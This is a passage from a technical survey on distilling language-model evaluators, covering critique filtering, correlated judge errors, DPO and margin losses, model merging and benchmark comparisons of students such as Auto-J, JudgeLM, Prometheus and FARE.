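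Before training anything, Jin and colleagues measured how much critique quality mattered. Phi-4 made 16 attempts at each question. The table shows how often at least one final answer was right on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The "best" critiques had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the opposite, where such cases existed.

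| Critique that Phi-4 received | IFEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| Worst | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Random | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| The one written for that attempt | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Best | 90.9% | 92.4% |

On the science questions, revising after bad critiques brought no improvement. On IFEval, scores rose by ten points even with the worst critiques, so most of the improvement probably came from having a second try. A filter based only on the outcome of the revision would keep many useless critiques on IFEval.

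Training on the filtered critiques raised Phi-4's average IFEval score from 61.6% to 68.7%. A smaller model's gain on science questions shrank from 4.5 points midway through training to 1 point by the end. Neither result shows how much the filter contributed.

#### Did the critique cause the improvement?

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured the effect of the second try separately. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same pieces of writing with different kinds of feedback. Before revision, the pieces averaged 72.33 out of 100.

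| Feedback before the revision | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different answer | +0.55 |
| A critique of this answer | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement would have happened without any critique. The researchers therefore gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B the question, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It scored whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the revision followed the critique, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. They used this score to train a critic, but a builder could also use it to filter critiques. Critics trained on this score produced a gain of 2.78 points, compared with 2.11 for critics trained only on whether the revision was better.

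This method again depends on the judge's opinion, although the choice of judge may not matter much. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored the same material, it picked the same best critique out of four for 89.5% of questions.

The choice of reviser matters more than the choice of critic. Larger critics wrote critiques that looked better on their own but produced little extra improvement, whereas larger revisers gained more from the same critiques. A builder who filters with a weak reviser might discard sound critiques that the reviser couldn't follow.

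Testing critiques by using them to revise answers has two further gaps when the critiques will train an evaluator. The test can't assess a critique explaining why an answer deserves full marks, because there is nothing to fix. It also doesn't check the score, so a critique that gives excellent advice but the wrong score would pass.

### Errors that agreement doesn't catch

Most of these filters detect disagreement, either within one model's output or between models. An error passes every consistency check if the teacher makes it every time and the model that checks its work makes it too.

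Kohli measured how often models are wrong on the same items, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the label was the majority choice of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same verdict, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99%. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the verdicts counted as wrong may have been defensible.

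In about half of the shared errors on those 51 items, the models reported a contradiction where people did not. A student trained only on unanimous verdicts would therefore still learn to report too many contradictions.

The loss of information depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as those of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

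Stronger models made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs from RewardBench 2, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as different versions of Gemini did, so mixing providers didn't solve the problem.

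We can use these figures to estimate what a second judge adds. Suppose a teacher is right on 92% of pairs, and the builder keeps only the pairs on which a second judge agrees. If the teacher and the second judge have error rates *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *r*, the share of pairs on which both are wrong is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

| Second judge | Pairs kept | Kept verdicts that are right |
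|---|---|---|
| 92% accurate, independent errors | 85% | 99% |
| 92% accurate, correlation of 0.56 (another frontier model) | 94% | 95% |
| 66% accurate, correlation of 0.07 (a small open-weight model) | 65% | 94% |

When a second frontier model filters the critiques, about 60% of the teacher's errors remain. The small model's errors are almost independent of the teacher's, but it makes so many that filtering with it discards a third of the data and the result is no more accurate. A good filter model would have to be accurate and make different errors from the teacher, and such models are hard to find.

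A filter model also adds its own biases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judge models mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer themselves. This leads them to overrate weaker models, especially those from the same company or family, and they also underrate stronger ones. A filter model weaker than the teacher may therefore discard some of the teacher's best judgements because it can't follow them.

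More sophisticated voting helps little. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate models, but even when the method could use the correct answers, it closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend labelling a small sample reliably, measuring which errors the judges share, and choosing a voting method based on the results. With 100 labelled examples from each of eight datasets on factual accuracy, their procedure chose an ordinary majority vote every time. A sample of 100 can give a rough error rate for the filtered data. But if 95% of the verdicts are right, it will contain only about five errors, too few to reveal a pattern such as judges reporting too many contradictions.

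## Training the student on the critiques that are kept

After filtering, the builder has a set of inputs, each with a critique and a verdict. The simplest way to use them is plain imitation by SFT. For an input *x* and a teacher's output with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training minimises the following, where P is the probability under the student:

loss = −[log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

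Li and colleagues calculated the loss only on the output, so Auto-J learned to write critiques but not the questions and answers that come before them.

Most students write the critique first and the verdict last. In a 200-token output, a single token, "A" or "B", may indicate the winner, and SFT gives that token the same weight as any other. A student can therefore reach a low loss by reproducing the teacher's style while choosing the wrong answer fairly often. Several later methods put extra weight on the verdict for this reason.

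### Leaving the criteria out

Li and colleagues first gave Auto-J the same list of criteria that GPT-4 had used, but students trained this way did badly and often just paraphrased the criteria. For the coat question, such a student might write that a good answer is accurate and shows its working, without checking whether $80 is the right price. This is probably because the teacher's critiques repeat many words from the list, so copying from the list is an easy way to predict them.

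Li and colleagues then removed the criteria from the training inputs and left the critiques unchanged. The student had to learn from the critiques what to look for in a plan or a poem. This technique is called context distillation because training moves what was in the teacher's prompt into the student's parameters.

The drawback is that users can't change Auto-J's built-in standards by editing a list. The Prometheus evaluators take a rubric as input and were trained on 1,000 different ones. That variety may be why they learned to apply a rubric, whereas Auto-J's early versions were trained on the same 58 lists repeatedly.

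### JudgeLM: changing the data to correct the student

Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, which cost about $4,000. They found three faults in students trained by plain imitation and changed the training data to address each one.

**Swapping the answers** addresses position bias. A program reverses the two answers in the input and swaps the scores and answer numbers in GPT-4's judgement to match, so no further calls to GPT-4 are needed. Li and colleagues did the same for Auto-J, and duplicated their single-answer records so that pairs would not dominate the training set.

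**Reference answers** supply facts the student may lack. A student can't detect a wrong date if it never learned the right one. Zhu and colleagues collected a reference answer for every question and had GPT-4 judge all the answer pairs again with the reference provided. GPT-4's scores changed for most pairs.

**Dropping references** addresses what the paper calls format bias. A student trained only on examples without references judged poorly when given one. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced a random share of the examples that had references with the versions that had none.

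Each change was tested on a student with 7 billion parameters and 3,500 training examples. Swapping raised the share of pairs that received the same verdict in both orders from 73.5% to 78.9%, and agreement with GPT-4 from 75.9% to 76.5%. The table shows how references affected agreement with GPT-4.

| Training examples | Tested without references | Tested with references |
|---|---|---|
| No references | 75.9% | 73.1% |
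| References in all examples | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| References randomly dropped | 76.9% | 80.4% |

In Zhu and colleagues' results, a mismatch between training and testing did real harm in only one direction, though they describe it as harmful in both. The student trained without references lost almost three points when it was given one. The student trained only with references, when tested without them, did about as well as the student trained without them.

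Adding data helped more than any of these changes. Trained on 100,000 examples without any of the changes, the same student agreed with GPT-4 on 83.7% of pairs and was consistent on 82.6%.

At that scale, the three changes together raised consistency but lowered agreement with the teacher. Without references at test time, the largest student (33 billion parameters) rose from 87.9% to 91.4% on consistency and fell from 90.1% to 89.0% on agreement. The smallest gained one point of consistency and lost 2.6 points of agreement. The lower agreement isn't necessarily a loss, because GPT-4 itself gave consistent verdicts on only 85.8% of these pairs, and a student more consistent than GPT-4 has to disagree with it sometimes.

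GPT-4's inconsistency also limits the benefit of swapping the order of the answers. If GPT-4 preferred an answer only because it came first, the swapped copy still marks that answer as the winner, now in second place. The student no longer learns to favour the first position, but it trains on the wrong verdict twice.

JudgeLM also reverses the usual order by giving its scores before its reasons, so a user who only wants scores can save time by stopping the model early. The smallest student took 3 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs without reasons and 50 minutes with them. Putting the reasons first barely changed agreement (75.5%, against 75.9% with scores first), but it made the position bias less lopsided. The student favoured the first answer on 15.1% of pairs, down from 19.8%, and the second on 10.6%, up from 6.7%.

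### One model for scores and pairs

A builder who wants one student to score single answers and also compare pairs can mix both kinds of example and train once, which is called joint training. Kim and colleagues found a better way for Prometheus 2. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, on the scored answers of the Feedback Collection and another copy on the pairs of the Preference Collection. They then merged the two sets of parameters into one model. In the simplest version, each parameter of the merged model is a weighted average:

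θ_final = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

Here θ_d is the parameters of the model trained on scores (direct assessment), θ_p is the parameters of the model trained on pairs, and α is the weight given to θ_d. If a parameter is 0.20 in one model and 0.30 in the other, and α is 0.5, the merged value is 0.25. The merged model is no larger than either original, so it takes no more compute to run. The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly discards some of the changes training made to each model's parameters and scales up the rest before averaging.

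| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Average correlation with GPT-4's scores | Average agreement with people on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 64.1% |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.8% |
| Pairs only | – | 72.6% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% |

For scoring, joint training was worse than leaving out the pairs, and merging was much better than either. Merging also helped a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, raising the correlation from 0.595 to 0.670 and agreement on pairs from 75.3% to 79.2%.

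The figure of 0.624 is probably slightly too high. It averages three benchmarks, and the FLASK score it uses, 0.659, is the larger model's result in the paper's main comparison. The smaller model's score there is 0.617, which would lower its average to 0.610. The gain on pairs is also uneven. On HHH Alignment, a set of pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the smaller model scored 80.1% after joint training but 74.7% after merging.

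Merging seems to help because it combines the scoring and comparison formats, and not just because averaging models often cancels out part of their random errors. When Kim and colleagues merged two models trained on scores with different random seeds, the correlation was 0.517, slightly below the 0.539 of a single model. They also varied α, and found that scoring was best at 0.5 and comparison at 0.3. A builder can adjust α after training, whereas changing the mix in joint training requires retraining.

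Nobody has explained why merging works so well here. Kim and colleagues suggest that the two tasks are similar enough for the separately trained parameters to combine, yet different enough to interfere when learned together. Dataset size may also matter, because the Preference Collection has twice as many examples as the Feedback Collection and could have dominated joint training. Joint training is not always a mistake, though, and Atla used it for Selene Mini.

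### Good and bad critiques together

SFT gives the student no examples of what to avoid. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) warns that it can make bad judgements more likely as well as good ones, because the two share most of their wording. In the coat example, a good critique and a bad one would both discuss the price and the working, and "Answer A is better" differs from "Answer B is better" by one letter. DPO instead trains the student on the difference between two critiques of the same input.

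With *c* for the chosen output and *r* for the rejected one, the loss in the form that *FairJudge* uses is:

L_DPO = −log σ(β[log π(*c*) − log π_ref(*c*) − log π(*r*) + log π_ref(*r*)])

Here π is the probability under the student, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the student before DPO. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly the loss responds to a change in π.

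The loss depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can fall while both become less likely. If β is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the good critique by 5 and that of the bad one by 25, the expression in brackets rises from 0 to 20. The loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the student is about 150 times less likely to write the good critique than before.

*Atla Selene Mini* addresses this by adding the ordinary SFT loss for the chosen output:

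L = L_DPO + αL_NLL, where L_NLL = −log π(*c*)

Here α sets the weight of the second term and is unrelated to the α used in merging. Atla tried 0.5 and 1, and chose 1. The second term applies only to chosen outputs, because applying it to rejected ones would make poor critiques more likely. Training made one pass through the data and took 16 hours on eight H100 processors.

In 70% of Atla's pairs, both outputs contained a critique and a verdict. The other 30% contained only verdicts, so the student could learn only which verdict was right. Atla took this mix from SFR-Judge, an earlier family of evaluators from Salesforce that also combined DPO with an SFT loss. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes a third kind of training pair in SFR-Judge, called response deduction, in which the model works backwards from a judgement to the answer it was about. The survey reports that SFR-Judge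 did best on 10 of 13 benchmarks, but this result compares it with other evaluators and doesn't show how much the rejected critiques or the verdict-only pairs contributed.

#### Where the bad critiques come from

Developers get rejected critiques in several ways. *J4R* (2025), which is mainly about reinforcement learning, also uses DPO to train a student on a teacher's successes and failures. *Think-J* (2025) trains an extra model, called a critic, to write whichever critique is missing.

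| Source | Chosen critique | Rejected critique |
|---|---|---|
| *Atla Selene Mini* | A model argues for the right verdict | A model argues for a wrong verdict |
| *J4R* | One of 20 samples from Llama 3.1 70B, with the right verdict | Another of the 20, with the wrong verdict |
| *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* | The student's own, with the right verdict | The student's own, with the wrong verdict or none |
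| *Think-J* | The student's own if right, otherwise the critic's | The critic's if the student was right, otherwise the student's own |
| *FairJudge* | A stronger teacher's | The current student's or a weaker judge's |

DPO trains the student on any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected critiques, including differences unrelated to judging. If the chosen critique always comes from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the student, the student can lower its loss by sounding more like the teacher. Similarly, a student trained on Atla's data can use the contradictions in the rejected critiques to tell them from the chosen ones, without learning to judge better.

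Taking both critiques from one model removes most of these clues, but it produces a pair only when the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong about the same question. In *J4R*, if all 20 samples gave the same verdict, the question stayed in the training set with a verdict and no critique.

Training on the contrast between better and worse critiques, as DPO does, seems useful, since Mahan and colleagues got better results from DPO than from SFT on data similar to the training data. Some builders use SFT first and DPO second. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), the paper behind an evaluator called RISE-Judge, argues that SFT teaches the student to assess an answer step by step, and that DPO then teaches it to find the errors. In one of the paper's examples, only the models trained with SFT went through the answer in detail, and only the one also trained with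 DPO reached the right verdict. But a single example can't show that the two stages generally have these separate effects.

### The case against the teacher's words

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, object to training on a teacher's critiques at all. During SFT, the student predicts each next word from text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it starts a critique in a way the teacher never would, it is in a situation that training didn't cover, and a small error can lead to a larger one. Researchers on imitation learning call this distribution shift. Xu and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on the choice of teacher.

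Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the student practises on its own text, but it takes a lot of computing power and is hard to keep stable on large datasets. Xu and colleagues, who work at Salesforce, looked for something in between. They started with 2.5 million examples that had labels but mostly no critiques, and divided them into batches. For each batch, their method goes through the following steps:

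1. The student judges every example four times.
2. A program compares the verdicts with the label, keeps one correct judgement at random, and discards the example if all four are wrong.
3. It removes the critique from a fixed share of the judgements and leaves only the verdict.
4. It sorts the examples so that those with four correct judgements come first and those with only one come last.
5. The student trains on them by SFT, and the updated student judges the next batch.

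This training produced FARE, a family of evaluators with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. The smaller model was trained in about 50 rounds of 50,000 examples each, and the larger in about 10 rounds of 250,000. The approach resembles *STaR*, except that *STaR* restarts from the original model in every round, while FARE continues from the latest one.

The label is the only check on these critiques, so lucky guesses get through, as in other rejection sampling.

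#### How much of the teacher is left

FARE's training still relies partly on other models' judgements. About 1.4 million of the examples come from existing datasets, whose labels Xu and colleagues attribute to people and frontier language models. If a proprietary model labelled the wrong answer in one of those pairs as better, the loop will keep the student's own critiques that agree with that label, and the student is then trained to justify the mistake.

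The other examples are less exposed to this. For questions with known answers, the researchers collected responses from 12 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and graded them against the answer key. For tool calling, a program introduced errors into correct calls, for example by removing arguments.

The smaller FARE model also began with imitation. Members of the Qwen team had said publicly that the finished versions of Qwen3 were hard to train further, so Xu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had no training as an assistant. They gave this model one round of SFT on judgements from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that had the right verdict, to produce Qwen3-8B-ColdStart. The larger model started from the finished gpt-oss-20B and needed no such step.

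On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, the ColdStart model scored 38.3, the ordinary Qwen3-8B 56.7 and the final FARE model 63.5. These scores show that the loop added a great deal, but not that the teacher's critiques caused the ColdStart model's low score. That model had only one round of training, and it started from a base model, which lacks much of what the ordinary Qwen3-8B had already learned. A fair test would train one student on a teacher's critiques and another on its own critiques, with the same 2.5 million labels, but Xu and colleagues don't report one. The best direct evidence for their argument is still Mahan and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 8B did worse on RewardBench after training on GPT-4's critiques than after training on its own.

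#### What mattered in the loop

Sorting the examples from easy to hard raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on ProcessBench from 53.4 to 58.0 but hardly changed its average on five sets of pairs (61.1 with sorting, 61.5 without). These test runs scored about five points below the released model on both measures.

The share of examples without critiques mattered less. The researchers tried shares from 30% to 70%, and the overall averages varied by about three points for the smaller model and two for the larger, with no steady trend. They chose 40% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger, though 70% did equally well for the smaller one.

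They also tested the finished models with and without a critique. For the larger model, the test without a critique also omitted the private reasoning that gpt-oss normally does first.

| Model | Pairs, with critique | Pairs, verdict only | ProcessBench, with critique | ProcessBench, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, 8 billion parameters | 66.0 | 69.2 | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| FARE, 20 billion parameters | 72.6 | 72.1 | 84.4 | 73.3 |

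The smaller model judges pairs better when it writes no critique. This fits the idea that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. Its critiques are also a poor guide to how it decides, since it can decide at least as well without them. Written reasoning clearly helps the larger model check a solution step by step, but makes little difference to its average score on pairs.

The students also became more consistent as they were trained on more data. The smaller model gave the same verdict in both orders on 72.6% of pairs after the cold start and on 82.3% at the end. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar rise when they trained JudgeLM on more examples, so more data seems to reduce position bias even without swapped copies.

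### CompassJudger-2: keeping the teacher but stressing the verdict

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) kept the teacher's text and changed the loss. The teacher is the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the smaller of the two students has 7 billion parameters. The teacher followed a fixed outline: what the user wants, each answer's strengths and weaknesses, the teacher's reasoning and its verdict. For preference data that had labels but no critiques, the teacher wrote eight judgements of each example, and the researchers discarded those that contradicted the label. They also had it rewrite judgements in older public datasets, many of which came from ChatGPT, and kept the new versions only if they matched human labels.

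The student learns the critique by ordinary SFT, but the verdict token gets its own loss:

L_margin = max(0, γ − log P(right verdict) + log P(wrong verdict))

This loss reaches zero only when the log-probability of the right verdict exceeds that of the wrong one by γ. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 10, so the student has to make the right verdict about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one. They present the method as reinforcement learning because the label acts as a reward. But the student still learns from critiques the teacher wrote, so the method does not address distribution shift.

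| Loss on the verdict token | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench | RMB | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 60.2 | 61.8 | 68.1 | 89.5 | 69.9 |
| A form of DPO | 60.6 | 61.1 | 66.4 | 90.1 | 69.5 |
| Margin | 60.5 | 63.1 | 73.9 | 91.0 | 72.1 |

The margin loss did best overall, but about two-thirds of its advantage over ordinary SFT comes from one benchmark, RMB. Such a large margin may also harm calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. It pushes the student towards near-certainty on every training pair, including close calls and mislabelled pairs, so the probability of its verdict is probably a poor guide to how sure it should be.

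Zhang and colleagues also mixed in general instructions unrelated to judging. Removing them hardly affected the student's judgements but weakened its other abilities, which narrow training on judgements can damage badly. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the student scored 74.5%, slightly above the 73.2% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while RISE-Judge, a model of the same family and size, scored 44.2%. An evaluator that follows instructions badly is also likely to have trouble with a new rubric or an unfamiliar output format.

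### Reinforcement learning

By 2026, reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts had become the dominant way to train evaluators, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026). In the usual version, GRPO, the student writes several judgements of the same input. Each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training then makes judgements that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

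Suppose the student judges the coat answers eight times and picks answer B five times. The average reward is 0.625, so the five right judgements score above average and the three wrong ones score below. FARE's loop would keep one of the five right judgements and ignore the rest, whereas GRPO also trains the student on the three wrong ones.

Every token in a judgement gets the same credit. A judgement that favours B because it is shorter gets the same reward as one that identifies the mistake about the $60, and the reward doesn't show which sentence led to the right verdict. This may be why unsound reasons became more common when Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with this kind of reward.

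Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, bring a teacher back to solve this problem. The student writes the critique, and the teacher's only job is to indicate how likely it would have been to write each token. For each token, the training signal is:

*a* = log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

Suppose the student writes that the two price changes "cancel". If it gave that token a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.03, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely at that point. If the teacher had given it 0.60, the signal would be +0.7. The student gets a correction at every token, on text that it might itself produce. Capping very large values prevents any single token from dominating.

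The teachers in this method are trained with reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues found that training one model on several kinds of judgement in turn made it lose some of its existing ability. After training on maths, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on safety questions in RewardBench fell from 71.9% to 68.9%. After further training on code, its accuracy on maths fell from 96.4% to 94.0%. They therefore trained separate copies of the same base model for maths, code and safety, and used each as the student's teacher in its own subject. As with Prometheus 2, learning the tasks separately and then combining them worked better than mixing them from the start. The average across eight benchmarks was 4.60% to 5.55% higher than with reinforcement learning on the mixed data, which would be about four points on an average of 80%.

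In a setup similar to Auto-J's, the teacher can have written criteria in its prompt while the student has none, so the student learns to apply the criteria without seeing them.

A builder whose teacher is proprietary mostly can't use this kind of teaching. It requires the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote, which an API that returns only finished text can't provide, and both models have to divide text into tokens in the same way. The builder can still buy critiques to imitate or verdicts to use as labels, but needs an open-weight teacher to correct the student token by token.

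## How closely students match teachers and people

An evaluator can agree closely with its teacher but much less closely with people or checkable facts. One example is Prometheus-7B, the smaller version of the first Prometheus evaluator, which the table compares with a November 2023 version of GPT-4. The two correlations come from Kim and colleagues, and the accuracy comes from *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024).

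| Does the evaluator match... | Test | Prometheus-7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| its teacher? | New answers that GPT-4 wrote to fit a score, as in the training data | 0.847 | 0.753 |
| people? | FLASK, with human scores for answers from four chatbots | 0.348 | 0.679 |
| the facts? | HaluEval-QA, judging whether answers are factual | 47.9% | 72.5% |

In the first row, the target is the assigned score, so GPT-4 can do worse than its own student. In the last row, Prometheus scored below the 50% that guessing would average, even though Huang and colleagues searched for the best pass mark for its scores.

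### Early results

Auto-J's verdicts matched human labels on 55.0% of its 1,392 test pairs, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4's. These figures look low partly because Li and colleagues counted a match only if the evaluator gave the same verdict with the answers in both orders and that verdict agreed with the human label. Each verdict could be either answer or a tie, so random guessing would score about 11%, and always answering "tie" would score 27%. The Llama 2 model that Li and colleagues trained to produce Auto-J scored 29.8%.

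Auto-J was nearly as consistent as GPT-4, giving the same verdict in both response orders on 83.4% of pairs, compared with 85.9% for GPT-4. The two differed mainly in the quality of their verdicts, and the gap varied by task. Auto-J trailed GPT-4 by about six points on creative and functional writing, 15 on summaries and 21 on code, but was slightly ahead on general communication.

Kim and colleagues later scored the same test in two other ways. When they left out the pairs that people called ties, Auto-J reached 76.6% and a later GPT-4 reached 83.1%. When they kept the ties and worked out each verdict from separate scores for the two answers, Auto-J fell to 43.5%. Auto-J's three results on the same pairs are very different, so a figure for "agreement with people" means little without the scoring rule.

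Auto-J's ratings of 1,993 individual answers had a correlation of only 0.57 with those of GPT-4, its teacher. But when Li and colleagues averaged its ratings for each of 53 open-source models, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4's. Averaging over hundreds of answers cancels much of the random error, so a student can rank models much as its teacher would and still be unreliable on any one answer.

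The results for Prometheus-13B differ even more. Its scores had a correlation of 0.897 with people's in the first *Prometheus* paper, but Kim and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.449 on FLASK. The first test used 45 custom rubrics, similar in form to those in the training data, whereas FLASK applies broad criteria to answers from ordinary chatbots. FLASK also seems to be hard for any evaluator, since GPT-4 reached only 0.679.

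On FLASK, the larger Prometheus 2 model's scores had a correlation of 0.555 with human scores, up from 0.420 for Mixtral, the model it started from, and close to Claude 3 Opus's 0.573. It still matched GPT-4 more closely than it matched people, with a correlation of 0.659 on the same answers. On new answers generated in the same way as its training data, its correlation with the assigned scores was 0.898.

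### Do fine-tuned evaluators become classifiers?

The early evaluators did best on tests that resembled their training data. Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and PandaLM (a 7-billion-parameter evaluator trained on GPT-3.5's choices) on all four projects' test sets, changing the prompts as little as possible. People labelled the PandaLM and Auto-J tests, and GPT-4 labelled the other two.

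| Evaluator | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.398 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.417 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.614 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 47.8% | 0.864 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.742 |

Prometheus was trained only to score single answers, and it got 24.6% on the JudgeLM test when it chose directly between two. The table gives its better results, which Huang and colleagues obtained by having it score each answer separately and then comparing the scores.

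Changing the format hurt performance most. Results were more mixed when the format stayed the same, and Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Auto-J's training data covered both formats and many kinds of request, so the results in the table may reflect narrow training data more than fine-tuning in general.

The four evaluators also did poorly on multi-turn conversations, choosing the right answer in 49% to 55% of pairs, compared with 67% for GPT-4. The largest gap was on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes four sets of pairs in which the wrong answer looks better, for instance because it is longer or more fluent. On these sets, the fine-tuned evaluators chose the right answer in only 17% to 47% of pairs, depending on the model and the set, while GPT-4 did so in 64% to 77%. Results this far below 50% suggest that the students had learned to reward such surface qualities and relied on them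 much more than GPT-4 did.

#### The evidence from smaller classifiers

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier fitted to one task. To test this, they trained three new models on each project's data. One was Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, which gave its verdicts as text. Another was Vicuna with a new output layer that could return only a class or a score. The third was DeBERTa, a text classifier about 20 times smaller.

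| Model | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, text output | 82.4% | 72.4% | 47.6% | 0.826 |
| Vicuna, class or score only | 82.2% | 70.9% | 46.8% | 0.846 |
| DeBERTa | 81.3% | 72.3% | 31.7% | 0.835 |

The ability to write text made almost no difference. DeBERTa did badly only on the Auto-J test, possibly because many of the inputs exceed its limit of 512 tokens. The three models also agreed with one another more than with GPT-4. On the Prometheus test, their scores correlated at 0.95 to 0.98 with each other and about 0.63 with GPT-4's.

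This is good evidence that a model can pass these tests without reasoning in words. It doesn't prove that the released evaluators work like DeBERTa, because two systems can reach the same verdict in different ways, but a high score on this kind of test isn't enough to rule that out.

The evidence that fine-tuned evaluators stop following instructions is weaker. When told to explain before deciding, JudgeLM and PandaLM both kept to their usual format. Adding worked examples lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%, but it also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the PandaLM test by 11 points, so the problem isn't limited to student models. Telling Auto-J which quality to judge barely changed its results on factual errors and toxicity, but raised its accuracy on a safety benchmark from 71.8% to 86.9%.

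#### Sending the uncertain cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues propose using the student for cases where it is more confident and sending the rest to a proprietary model. They estimate confidence from how widely the student spreads its probability over possible next tokens, compared with the same measure for the model it was trained from. They send the half of the cases with the lowest confidence to GPT-4.

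With this method, JudgeLM's average over four tests rose from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% of GPT-4 alone, at half the API cost. Part of the gain follows from the test design, since GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of the four tests. The method also doesn't suit organisations that chose an open-weight evaluator because they must keep their data in-house.

### Training on many tasks

Later developers addressed this problem by training on more kinds of judgement. Xu and colleagues cite earlier evaluators that had large, varied training sets and could handle new tasks, prompts and criteria. They trained FARE on five kinds of task, including checking an answer against a reference and finding errors in individual steps.

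Two benchmarks in *Atla Selene Mini* show that the breadth of an evaluator's training can matter. InfoBench and LLM-AggreFact require a classification, such as yes or no, which Prometheus 2 was not trained to give.

| Evaluator | InfoBench | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2, 7 billion parameters | 48.6% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with no evaluator training | 89.4% | 75.6% |
| Selene Mini, trained from Llama 3.1 8B | 91.5% | 77.8% |

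Prometheus 2 started from a different model, so the comparison isn't exact, but its narrow training probably damaged an ability that Selene Mini's broader training preserved and slightly improved.

Selene Mini also improved on subjects outside its training data. Its agreement with expert labels rose from 66% to 72% on questions about company finances, and from 64% to 74% on conversations between a medical chatbot and a simulated patient. It kept its advantage over Llama on RewardBench when the prompts were rewritten in formats such as Markdown or JSON. But it was less accurate than Llama on LFQA, a benchmark of long answers, scoring 68.8% compared with 73.0%.

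Broad training may also make it easier to add a new skill. FARE's 20-billion-parameter version was nearly 12 points better than gpt-oss-20B, the model it started from, at judging the quality of tests for computer code. Training on 15,000 more pairs about code added another 10 points. Even the much larger gpt-oss-120B scored only 32% on this task.

### Harder tests

In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Selene Mini scored 89.1% on RewardBench but only 21.1% on JudgeBench, where GPT-5 scored 84.9%. Part of the drop is due to the scoring rule. For JudgeBench, Xu and colleagues used consistent accuracy, which counts a judgement as correct only if the evaluator is right in both orders of the two responses. Guessing independently in each order therefore scores 25% on average, instead of the usual 50%.

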